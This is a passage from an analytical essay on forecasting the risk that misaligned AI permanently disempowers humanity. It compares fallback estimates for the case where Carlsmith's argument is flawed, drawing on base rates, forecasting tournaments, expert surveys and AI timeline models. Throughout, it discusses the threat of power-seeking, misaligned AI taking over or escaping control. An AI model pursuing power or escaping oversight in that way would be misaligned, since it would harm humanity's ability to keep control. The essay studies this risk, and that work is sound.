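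The fallback also has to be for the same event as the model's estimate. Carlsmith's X is the permanent disempowerment of humanity by misaligned AI by 2070. Forecasters more often estimate the chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity, or everyone, by 2100. Their estimates would exclude a takeover that left nearly everyone alive, which counts as Carlsmith's X. They would include a pandemic that terrorists engineered with AI's help, if it killed enough people, but X would not.

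### Earlier inventions and earlier species

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in 2023 that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology as radical as AI, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press, and that society should go ahead with it. Alexander was unsure what Cowen's argument was, so he considered several versions in his reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. In one, the base rate of things killing humanity is very low, and the arguments about AI are too uncertain to justify an estimate far from it.

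Alexander supplies a possible base rate. There have been about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none has killed everyone. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a probability of 1/102, or about 1%, that the next one will.

He then offers a rival base rate. About a dozen times, he says, a species in the human lineage has given rise to a more intelligent one, and each time the successor wiped out its predecessor. By the same rule, 12 cases out of 12 give a probability of 13/14, or 93%. People on LessWrong call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". Alexander argues that anyone who chooses a base rate has to justify the choice, and that Cowen had not done so.

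Both of these classes have weaknesses. Printing presses and steam engines do not make plans, so their record is weak evidence about systems that do. Some of the earlier species probably evolved gradually into their successors, in which case nobody wiped them out. Most species less intelligent than humans are also still alive. That is some comfort if X is extinction, but much less if X is disempowerment, because chimpanzees have survived without having any say in whether people cut down their forests.

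A narrower class is technology that companies develop for profit. Nearly all of it has turned out fine or very good, with rare exceptions such as leaded petrol. This class is better than "all inventions" because it includes a reason to expect the record to continue: AI companies have a strong commercial incentive to make their products safe enough to use. But manufacturers have often made products safe by correcting them after accidents, and drivers used leaded petrol for decades before governments banned it. A catastrophe that permanently disempowers humanity would leave no opportunity to make such corrections.

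Base rates do pass the double-counting test, since they owe nothing to Carlsmith's premises. The difficulty is deciding which of them is relevant.

### Failed predictions of doom

People have often predicted the end of the world, and it has not happened. These failed predictions, unlike a list of inventions, are the right kind of reference class for the fallback, because in each case an argument for disaster turned out to be wrong. If 200 such arguments had failed and no disaster had followed, Laplace's rule would give a fallback probability of disaster of about 0.5%.

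The record of failed doomsday predictions is weaker evidence than it looks because, as with the LHC's safety record, nobody would be left to report a prediction that came true. The record also mixes religious prophecies with physical calculations, such as those about igniting the atmosphere.

Alexander makes a different objection in an essay on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024). In his example, a doctor warns a patient not to take 100 mg of an experimental drug, because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. If the patient keeps raising the dose, the doctor's warnings may be wrong repeatedly until one is right. A cautious person will usually warn too early, so a series of failed warnings is not good evidence that the next dose is safe.

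How much the risk rises after each safe step depends on how likely it is that any dose is lethal. Suppose the lethal dose is equally likely to be any of ten steps. The chance that the next step kills the patient is 10% at the start and 20% after five safe steps. But if there was initially a 50% chance that the drug is harmless at every dose, the five safe steps also make it more likely that the drug is harmless, so the risk of the next step rises only from 5% to 6.7%. Failed warnings about weaker AI systems are therefore only weak evidence that stronger ones are safe.

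### Market prices

Investors have money at stake, so they have a reason to get their predictions right. Cowen has challenged people who worry about AI to name investments that would pay off if they are correct. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, answered that such people had mostly given him optimistic investment advice. For example, they told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and he made money.

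We cannot learn much about the chance of extinction from share prices. A share might be worth $100 if humanity survives and nothing if it does not. An investor who puts the risk of extinction at 10% still has no reason to sell that share for $90, because the $90 would also be worthless if humanity died out. Bets on extinction have the same problem, because nobody would be left to collect the winnings.

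The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that interest rates should rise when people expect AI either to kill them or to make them rich, because those people have less reason to save and borrowers must offer more to attract their money. They concluded from the low rates at the time that markets did not expect AI to transform the world, for good or ill, within about 30 years.

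In standard economic models, a 1% yearly chance of extinction raises inflation-adjusted interest rates by about one percentage point. A 5% chance spread evenly over the 44 years to 2070 comes to about 0.12% a year, and its effect would be too small to detect among everything else that moves interest rates. A 50% chance comes to about 1.6% a year, and its effect would be easier to see. Low rates are therefore some evidence that investors do not expect catastrophe, but they are consistent with a fallback of either zero or 5%. Investors may also not have thought about it.

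### Superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together specialists and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mainly about politics and economics. Participants exchanged arguments in teams and competed for prizes. The institute introduced the results in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

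The table gives median probabilities that AI will cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. The lower rows come from a newer panel that the institute surveyed in May and June 2026.

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
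| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For outright extinction by 2100, the 2022 medians were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI specialists.

Superforecasters come closer than most to passing the double-counting test, because they were mostly unconvinced after hearing the case for catastrophe from people who believed it. But their figures are still overall estimates. If a superforecaster gave 20% weight to an argument like Carlsmith's, which estimates the risk at 5%, an overall estimate of 2.13% would imply a fallback of about 1.4%.

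The organisers had hoped that discussion would bring the two groups together, but Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that it did not. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people chosen for their disagreement, a project described in its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group changed its estimate much. The participants also looked for events in the next few years that would settle the disagreement, but one of the best they found would, in expectation, narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

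The groups' estimates were much closer for the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, for severe harm from AI, including extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. This category is broader than existential catastrophe, but the result suggests that many sceptics' doubts were more about when AI would cause severe harm than about whether it could. Their 0.12% would therefore be a poor fallback for an estimate with no deadline.

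### The forecasters' record on AI

We can check a forecaster's timing against events. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to complete software tasks that take people three hours with 80% reliability by the end of the year. AI reached that level in April.

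Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that a few months earlier top forecasters had put the chance of AI solving one in 2026 at 5%. He calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well on other subjects keep underestimating how fast AI will progress. Specialised AI forecasters, which now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, also underestimate it.

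These errors weaken the case for using superforecasters' figures, but they concern how fast AI improves, and forecasters have a better record on its effects. Todd adds that most of them, himself included, correctly expected no large impact on employment or economic growth by now. People at the other extreme have made errors too. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. They found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and later revised that figure to about 75%.

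*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) provides a rough way to correct the superforecasters' 2.13% for the speed of AI progress. The median expert on its panel gave a probability of catastrophe by 2100 that was five times as high if progress up to 2030 is rapid than if it is slow. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks, while in the slow one it remains a capable assistant. Multiplying 2.13% by five gives about 11%, but this overcorrects because the 2.13% already included some chance of rapid progress.

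An overall figure from this panel would require the probability of each scenario. The panel's 23% figure for rapid progress is a forecast of the share of panel members who would vote in 2030 that this scenario best matched events, though readers have sometimes taken it as the scenario's probability. Someone can be sure that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. After criticism, the organisers corrected the description in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

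*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that superforecasters' average rating of AI's likely importance by 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale in nine months, about twice the rise among experts. Superforecasters also now give a higher median probability than experts, 70% compared with 62%, that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. These results make it harder to dismiss their low figures for global catastrophe as a failure to take AI seriously.

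### Surveys of experts

AI Impacts, a research group, runs the largest survey of AI researchers. In 2023 it surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading venues, and the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%.

The answers depended on the wording. Respondents asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment gave a median of 5%. Those asked for the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI gave a median of 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so they did not necessarily contradict themselves, but a fallback based on these answers is imprecise because it doubles with the wording.

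Critics also suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to reply, and only about 17% of those invited answered the 2022 survey. Katja Grace, who has led the survey four times, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate the soundness of the survey's methods because of misunderstandings. Even a perfect sample would not fix the double-counting problem, because the survey does not separate respondents who accept an argument like Carlsmith's from those who worry for other reasons.

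This problem is worse for specialists in AI risk. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where such arguments are common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety and related fields answered a survey before a summit on existential security. Their median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. These people know the subject well, but few of them could have reached that number without the arguments that the fallback assumes are wrong.

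Warnings from inside AI companies raise the same question. A leading researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10% (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Insiders may have evidence from unreleased models, which would be independent of Carlsmith's premises, but readers cannot tell from a percentage alone how much of it comes from such evidence.

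Other surveys ask about a different event. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts on 24 risks. In a Delphi study, participants answer over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing how others responded. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) summarised one result as a one-in-five chance, within five years, of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that could kill millions. Neither outcome is the permanent disempowerment of humanity, so 20% is not a fallback for Carlsmith's X.

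Bentham's Bulldog considers deferring to particular people instead. Ord, who helped devise the formula, puts the risk from AI at about 10%, the researcher Carl Shulman at 20%, and Alexander and Eli Lifland at about a third. The blogger notes that even slight deference to such people raises a low estimate. Suppose someone starts at 1% and then decides to give that figure only 90% of the weight. If they put 2% of the weight on a risk of 30% and the remaining 8% on no risk at all, their estimate rises to 1.5%.

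That is a good reason to revise an overall estimate, but it doesn't make Ord's 10% a fallback. If well-informed people find an argument convincing, that is evidence the argument is sound, so it belongs in the formula as a lower chance of a flaw.

### Even odds from ignorance

If the decomposition fails and nothing replaces it, a person might claim to know nothing about the outcome and choose 50%. Alexander agrees that 50% is the right answer for a statement nobody can understand, such as "bloxors are greeblic". He writes that anyone who gives a different probability for such a statement is relying on more than ignorance.

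The rule works for bloxors because nothing distinguishes the statement from its denial. But readers understand the claim "Misaligned AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2070", and they know that it describes one specific outcome with a deadline. Extending the deadline to 2170 would make the outcome more likely, yet a person following the rule would still say 50%.

As with colliders, the answer also depends on how people list the possibilities. Alexander considers another version of Cowen's argument, in which the future could go perhaps a hundred ways, so each has about a 1% chance. He replies that the same reasoning would make an approaching alien starship look safe, since anyone can think of a hundred things the aliens might want besides killing everyone.

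Alexander did not use 50% for AI himself. His own estimate was 33%, which he reached after thinking about the question for years.

### Surprises in a first attempt

Yudkowsky has argued for a high fallback by comparing AI to rocketry. People who build the first rocket are sure to be wrong about something, but it would be very surprising if their mistake made the rocket fly twice as high on half the fuel, since most mistakes make it explode. If aligning a superintelligent AI on the first attempt is similar, then when people are wrong about AI, the outcome will usually be worse than they expected.

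Lauro Langosco, an AI safety researcher, developed this idea in a 2023 essay by distinguishing situations that are safe by default from those that fail by default. Modern aviation is the first kind, since an accident usually requires several things to go wrong at once. A newly written computer program is the second kind. It usually crashes the first time someone runs it, and after the programmer fixes one bug, another makes it crash again. Systems under attack by a capable adversary also tend to fail by default. If a company's head of security thinks its software is insecure, the fact that nobody fully understands the software should not reassure anyone.

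On this view, two people who put the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% and 90% may be equally uncertain about the details. They disagree about whether AI is more like aviation or an untested program, and appealing to uncertainty does not settle that disagreement.

Langosco still thinks that doubt about one's model should lower a very high estimate. Langosco describes someone whose model gives a 99% chance of catastrophe. That person thinks the model is almost certainly wrong, and that most surprises would make things worse but some could help. For example, regulation might delay advanced AI by ten years, or researchers might find better ways to understand what happens inside AI systems. Each of these is unlikely, but together they have about a 10% chance, so the overall estimate falls to 90%. Langosco presents these numbers as plausible, not as a personal forecast.

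The essay does not give a fallback, but the formula shows which values are compatible with a move from 99% to 90%.

| Chance of a flaw | Fallback implied by moving from 99% to 90% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 20% | 54% |
| 50% | 81% |
| 90% | 89% |

If the chance of a flaw is below about 9.1%, the move is impossible, because even a fallback of zero would leave the estimate above 90%.

The phrase "almost certainly wrong" suggests the last row, in which AI is nearly as dangerous if the model fails as if it holds. But a model can be wrong in its details and still be adequate for the estimate. Langosco gives the example of people who, in February 2020, put a 90% chance on Covid becoming a disaster. They got many details wrong but were right about the outcome. If most mistakes are like that, the chance of a flaw that undermines the estimate could be 10%, and the fallback only 9%. So two people could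 make the same adjustment and still disagree sharply about what happens if the model fails.

Critics of the rocket comparison, including the AI researcher Quintin Pope, object that the effect of a mistake depends on what the mistaken person predicted. A mistake by engineers who expect their rocket to fly tends to make it fail, but if someone who argued that rockets cannot fly is mistaken, the rocket flies. Yudkowsky argues that alignment will almost certainly fail, so a flaw in his argument is a reason for more optimism.

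Others doubt that AI developers get only one attempt. Bentham's Bulldog points out that space probes often work, though engineers cannot repair them after launch either. Developers can also experiment on weaker AI systems first, and the blogger expects most of what they learn to carry over to stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that methods that work on an AI too weak to escape may fail on one strong enough to do so. This dispute is about how hard alignment is, which is Carlsmith's third premise. If a fallback is high because alignment is very hard, the fallback overlaps with the argument it is meant to replace.

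The right fallback also depends on which argument is flawed. A flaw in a case for 99% removes a reason for near-certainty, while a flaw in Carlsmith's case for 5% might mean either that he overlooked most of the danger or that he saw danger that isn't there. The probability of catastrophe need not be the same after finding either flaw, so Langosco's implied figures cannot simply be applied to Carlsmith's model.

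### Refusing to give a number

Some people think no fallback can be defended. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from well-tested physics. AI catastrophe has no suitable set of past cases and no well-tested theory. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and nobody can measure how good that judgement is for events this rare.

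Forecasting tournaments are a poor test of who can estimate the risk of rare disasters. A common scoring method penalises forecasters by the square of their error. If an event does not happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance loses 0.0001 points, and one who gave it 0.01% loses almost nothing. It would take a very large number of similar questions to find out which of them was more accurate, and a superforecaster's record on elections is no substitute for that evidence.

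In a 2025 essay that described AI as a "normal technology", Narayanan and Kapoor recommended making society more resilient, for instance by strengthening defences against cyberattacks, because this is useful under many views of the future. They also argued that AI will spread slowly and that people can keep control of it. These arguments support a low probability of catastrophe, though Narayanan and Kapoor don't give a number.

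Their advice is sensible for easy precautions that would be worthwhile anyway. It helps less with a decision that could require large sacrifices, such as whether to stop developing more capable systems. Anyone who goes ahead is acting as if the risk is low enough to accept, whether or not they state a figure.

In his reply to Cowen, Alexander describes a different mistake, which he calls the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. It is the argument that everything will be fine because the future is completely unpredictable. He compares it to the first weeks of Covid, when doctors said there was no evidence that the virus could spread between people. Nobody had studied the question yet, but many listeners concluded that the virus could not spread that way. Narayanan and Kapoor do not commit this fallacy, since they conclude only that policy should not rest on the estimates. But someone who drops the fallback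 from the formula because it is unknown commits the fallacy, because leaving the term out has the same effect as setting it to zero.

### Two flaws that need different fallbacks

These proposals all treat "the decomposition is flawed" as a single condition, but Carlsmith's argument could fail in several ways, some of which would make his risk estimate too high and others too low.

If the model omits a route to catastrophe but Carlsmith's six numbers are otherwise right, their product of 5% is a lower bound on the risk, so the fallback must be higher. It would be about 10% if omitted routes make up half of the total risk.

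The flaw could also be a mistaken account of AI motives. It would have to go deeper than alignment turning out to be fairly easy, since Carlsmith already gives a 60% chance that his third premise is false. For example, the advanced AI systems people build might have no stable aims, and so might not seek power to achieve them. The listed route would then lose nearly all its probability. The remaining risk would come from routes that do not depend on such motives, which count only if X includes them. The fallback might be 0.5% for a takeover by misaligned AI, but could be several per cent for any AI catastrophe, including deliberate misuse.

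Carlsmith could also have underestimated the risk by misjudging AI systems' motives. They might seek power in situations where he expected them not to, and a reader who thinks this likely needs a higher fallback.

The overall fallback is the average of the fallbacks for each flaw, weighted by how likely each flaw is. If a flawed model has a 60% chance of omitting routes to catastrophe, with a fallback of 10%, and a 40% chance of assuming imaginary motives, with a fallback of 0.5%, the average is 6.2%. Mixing this in raises an estimate of 5%. If the chances are 20% and 80% instead, the average is 2.4%, which lowers the estimate. Two people can therefore agree on the fallback for each flaw but disagree about whether the estimate should rise or fall, because they disagree about how likely each flaw is.

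### Mixed estimates for a 5% model

The table applies the proposed fallbacks to a model estimate of 5%. It ignores the differences between the events that forecasters were asked about.

| Fallback | Value | Mixed estimate, 30% chance of a flaw | Mixed estimate, 50% chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the 2023 collaboration | 0.12% | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| Failed predictions of doom | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.8% |
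| Major inventions | 1% | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.13% | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress | 10% | 6.5% | 7.5% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | 25% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| Even odds | 50% | 18.5% | 27.5% |
| Langosco's sketch, with a 50% chance of a flaw | 81% | 27.8% | 43.0% |
| More intelligent successor species | 93% | 31.4% | 49.0% |

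The choice among the low fallbacks hardly changes the mixed estimate, and it matters far less than whether to take the high fallbacks seriously. A fallback from zero to 5% gives a mixed estimate between 3.5% and 5% if the chance of a flaw is 30%, and between 2.5% and 5% if it is 50%. Resolving the long dispute between superforecasters who say 2% and sceptics who say 0.12% would therefore change the estimate by about one percentage point at most.

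A fallback between about 1% and 10% is easier to defend than either extreme. A fallback much below 1% requires confidence that AI resembles earlier inventions, but developers are trying to build something that can outperform people at most work. Most figures far above 10% come from people who already accept an argument like Carlsmith's, or from a rule for ignorance that gives a different answer when someone rewords the question. With a 30% chance of a flaw, this range gives a mixed estimate between 3.8% and 6.5%.

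The fallback can be above the top of the range, because even a small chance that Yudkowsky is right about surprises raises the average a lot. A reader who is 90% confident that the right fallback is 3%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 80%, should use a fallback of 10.7%.

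## Estimates that carry out the mixture

Most people who publish a probability of AI catastrophe give a single number, and readers have to guess how much of it comes from one argument. A few forecasters show the parts separately. The Modelling Transformative AI Risk project did this in 2023 with an interactive model that combines Carlsmith's six premises with broader comparisons. It runs in Analytica, a program for building models as diagrams of linked quantities.

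### Carlsmith's premises with adjustable weights

The user picks a deadline and enters a probability for each premise, and the program multiplies them. It also includes the answers of the researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy. Their median result is 9.15%, though individual results vary enormously. A few reviewers have no result because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's decomposition. They probably have the strongest doubts about the argument's structure, so the median leaves out the opinions most relevant to estimating the chance that the argument is flawed.

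Users then choose weights for their own answers and each reviewer's, and the weighted result is the "world model" estimate. An optional setting replaces each answer with a distribution fitted to the reviewers' spread. With this setting, half of the simulated results fall below 1%, but this low median is misleading in the same way as Froolow's.

The next inputs come from the outside view, for which the project discusses five comparisons:

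- new species that displaced older ones
- past predictions of human extinction
- claims that the present century is the most important in history
- long-range forecasts in general
- forecasts about transformative technologies

The calculation uses none of these directly. After thinking about them, the user enters two credences between 0 (no risk) and 1 (certain catastrophe) and weights for averaging them.

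Finally, the program combines the world model with the outside view. The outside view has a fixed weight of 1, and the user chooses the weight of the world model. The project's instructions use a weight of 3 as their example. If the world model gives 5% and the outside view gives 1%, the weighted average is

(3 × 5% + 1 × 1%) / 4 = 4%.

The default setting gave the world model more weight than the outside view. Participants in a workshop on the project thought the outside view deserved more weight and suggested a ratio of 1:1, which lowers the result to 3%. The table shows how much the other inputs matter.

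| World model | Outside view | Result at 3:1 | Result at 1:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (Carlsmith) | 1% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| 9.15% (median reviewer) | 1% | 7.1% | 5.1% |
| 5% (Carlsmith) | 20% | 8.8% | 12.5% |

Changing the weights from 3:1 to 1:1 lowers the first result by one percentage point. Using the reviewers' median instead of Carlsmith's figure raises it by three.

### What a 3:1 weight means

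The project describes the different views as competing experts, and the weights express how much the user trusts each one. The calculation has the same form as Ord and colleagues' formula with a 75% chance that the argument is sound. But a person can trust Carlsmith's reasoning three times as much as a historical comparison without believing that the reasoning has a 75% chance of being sound.

The weight equals P(sound) only if the outside figure is the probability of catastrophe *given that the decomposition has failed*. Under the instructions, the outside figure instead measures how strongly the outside arguments support catastrophe "by themselves".

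Suppose a user enters 20% because more intelligent species have often displaced less intelligent ones. The user then learns that Carlsmith's argument fails because advanced AI systems have no tendency to seek power. That discovery also weakens the comparison with species, and the user's estimate might fall to 2%. With a 75% chance that the argument is sound, the correct mixed estimate is

0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 2% = 4.3%,

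but entering 20% gives 8.8%. The mistake doubles the result and also reverses the direction of the correction, since 4.3% is below Carlsmith's 5% and 8.8% is above it.

Some of the project's comparisons should affect the weight given to Carlsmith's argument, not the outside figure. If long-range forecasts are often wrong, his argument may be flawed, but that does not show how likely catastrophe is if the argument fails. A user could easily count this evidence twice. Someone who combines Carlsmith's 5% with an outside figure of 3%, weighted 3:1, gets 4.5%. Changing the weight to 1:1 because forecasts are unreliable lowers the result to 4%. Then cutting the outside figure to 1% for the same reason lowers it to 3%.

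The workshop participants' reasons for a 1:1 weight were similarly mixed. They noted that few people outside the field had examined the arguments about AI risk closely, which bears on the chance that the model is flawed. They also noted that investors did not seem to expect transformative AI soon, which is evidence about what will happen. And they thought Carlsmith's model was biased towards optimism because it includes many separate ways for humanity to survive. If so, the fallback should be above the model estimate, and giving more weight to a low outside figure lowers the result when it should rise.

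The project's builders recognised that outside comparisons may not correct such a systematic bias. They suggested adding other models, including a shorter version of Carlsmith's argument with three steps: when advanced AI arrives, how hard it is to align, and whether a misaligned system takes over. This would replace part of the vague "flawed" case with a specific alternative, as the food inspector did when she added contaminated test strips to her list.

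### Model dates and adjusted dates

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, regularly publishes its model's results beside its members' own forecasts. These forecasts estimate when AI will reach certain abilities, not the probability of a catastrophe, so they bear mainly on Carlsmith's first premise, that people will be able to build such systems.

In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, January 2026), Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo call their own forecasts "all-things-considered". They define these as forecasts of what will happen in the world, including adjustments to the model's output.

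Lifland was already making such adjustments in April 2025. Two versions of the group's first model gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, an AI that outperforms human programmers. Lifland's own median was 2030, partly because the model might be muddled, rest on a poor framework or leave things out. He also gave some weight to other models and rules of thumb, which mostly gave later dates.

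The AI Futures Project released a new model in December 2025. *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that the group's members base their views partly on the model and partly on intuition. They still value the model because it is hard to combine many considerations without one, and because it helps them see which arguments matter most.

A forecaster whose intuition clashes with a model can reasonably give the model most of the weight if he thinks his intuition is less reliable. In the comments that the AI Futures Project published alongside its new model, a reader quoted one of the forecasters as having noticed such a clash. The forecaster had mostly followed the model, which moved his forecast later, and the reader asked why anyone else should trust a forecaster who lacked confidence in his own thoughts.

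By January 2026 Lifland was moving some of the new model's forecasts later and others earlier. His median for an *automated coder* was about 1.5 years later than the model's. This is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. His median for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work was January 2035, about 1.5 years earlier than the model's. He thought the model underestimated the speed of progress after automated coding because it left out AI's effects on hardware research and the wider economy.

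These omissions differ from the hidden flaws that Ord and colleagues had in mind, because Lifland could name the omissions and knew which way they would move the date. He could in principle have added them to the model. Only part of his adjustment was for mistakes that nobody had identified.

### Working backwards from an adjustment

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in the spring Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland moved his earlier by a similar amount.

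By August the group had three ways to estimate how capable an automated coder would have to be, based on the length of the tasks AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. Each forecaster assigned weights to these methods, and the model combined the results (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

The three forecasters then adjusted the output differently. Kokotajlo stayed close to the model's output and became slightly more confident, because all three methods gave similar dates. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods share the rest of the model and the same person chose the inputs for each. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

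Lifland again moved his date for an automated coder later to allow for unknown mistakes, though by less than in 2025 because the new model was better tested. Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident. He lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%.

Halstead did not state a chance of a flaw or a fallback, but his changes limit what they could be. If the whole change were an allowance for a flawed model, the formula would give these values, taking "nearly 90%" as 90%:

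| Chance of a flaw | Implied chance of an automated coder by 2030, if the model is flawed | The same, by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 30% | 37% | 57% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% |

The chance of a flaw would have to be at least one in seven, since a smaller chance could not bring 70% down to 60% even with a fallback of zero. The table shows what Halstead's adjustment would mean if it were purely an allowance for error, but he also had specific considerations in mind. For instance, unreliable or poorly aligned AI might hold back automation, while progress in AI's judgement about research might bring it sooner.

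### When the model is surprised

In November 2026 the group revised its forecasts again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), this implies that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

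An unlikely result is some evidence that a model is flawed, but how much depends on how likely the result would be if the model *were* flawed. Suppose a reader had put the chance of a flaw at 30% and thought that a flawed model would leave a 20% chance of such a speed-up. If a sound model gives it 4%, the chance of a flaw rises to

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.04) = 68%.

If the speed-up had the same 4% chance with or without a flaw, the chance of a flaw would stay at 30%. The reader has to choose the 20% by judgement, as in the food inspector's case.

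Lifland and his co-authors looked for the model's mistake but reached no strong conclusion. They kept using the model after discarding simulated futures that did not match METR's estimate. In the remaining simulations, the median date was February 2027 for a *superhuman AI researcher*, an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff, even if they were the best in the world. Discarding simulations updates the model's parameters but keeps its structure, so the February 2027 estimate still depends on the model being sound.

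The group compared this date with simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the authors concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028. The adjusted forecast was therefore a judgement across several methods, most of which gave later dates than the filtered model, whereas Lifland's January forecast had been a fixed shift from one model's date.

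Others drew different conclusions from the same evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. The group's model also assumes that an AI able to do that research will soon lead to AI that excels at nearly everything. Sceptics often doubt this because progress in other fields may depend on data that is slow to collect. METR's estimate did not test this assumption, so it gives them no new reason to accept it.

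### Ord's broad timelines

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord proposes a different way to allow for error in forecasts of AI progress. He argues that people should respond to lasting disagreement among experts by spreading their probability over a wide range of dates. Anyone who chooses a narrow range must think that equally well-informed people who disagree are very unlikely to be right.

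Ord says one could do much worse than mix the forecasts of three experts with very different median dates. Suppose one expert gives a 70% chance of some kind of AI by 2030, another gives 10%, and a reader trusts them equally. The mixture is 40%, the same as if the reader gave the first expert's model a 50% chance of being flawed and used 10% as the fallback. A rival forecast can therefore serve as a fallback, as long as it does not rely on the model assumed to have failed.

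The table shows Ord's forecast alongside the AI Futures Project's August forecasts, but their milestones differ. Ord's milestone is AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

| Forecaster | Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
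| Halstead | Automated coder | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | Automated coder | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Ord | Transformative AI | About 2029 | 2038 | About 2126 |

Broadening a forecast lowers the probability that AI arrives by 2030 for someone who was nearly certain of it, and raises it for someone who had dismissed the possibility. Halstead's and Lifland's forecasts are also broad, with a 10% chance that automated coding takes until at least 2050 or 2070.

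Ord warns against reducing such a forecast to one date. He splits Kokotajlo's earlier forecast for AI that matches top experts into US presidential terms, which gives 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later ones. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability. But Ord does not separate a model's result from an allowance for its flaws, so readers cannot see how much each contributes to the forecast's breadth.

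### Can anyone score the adjustment?

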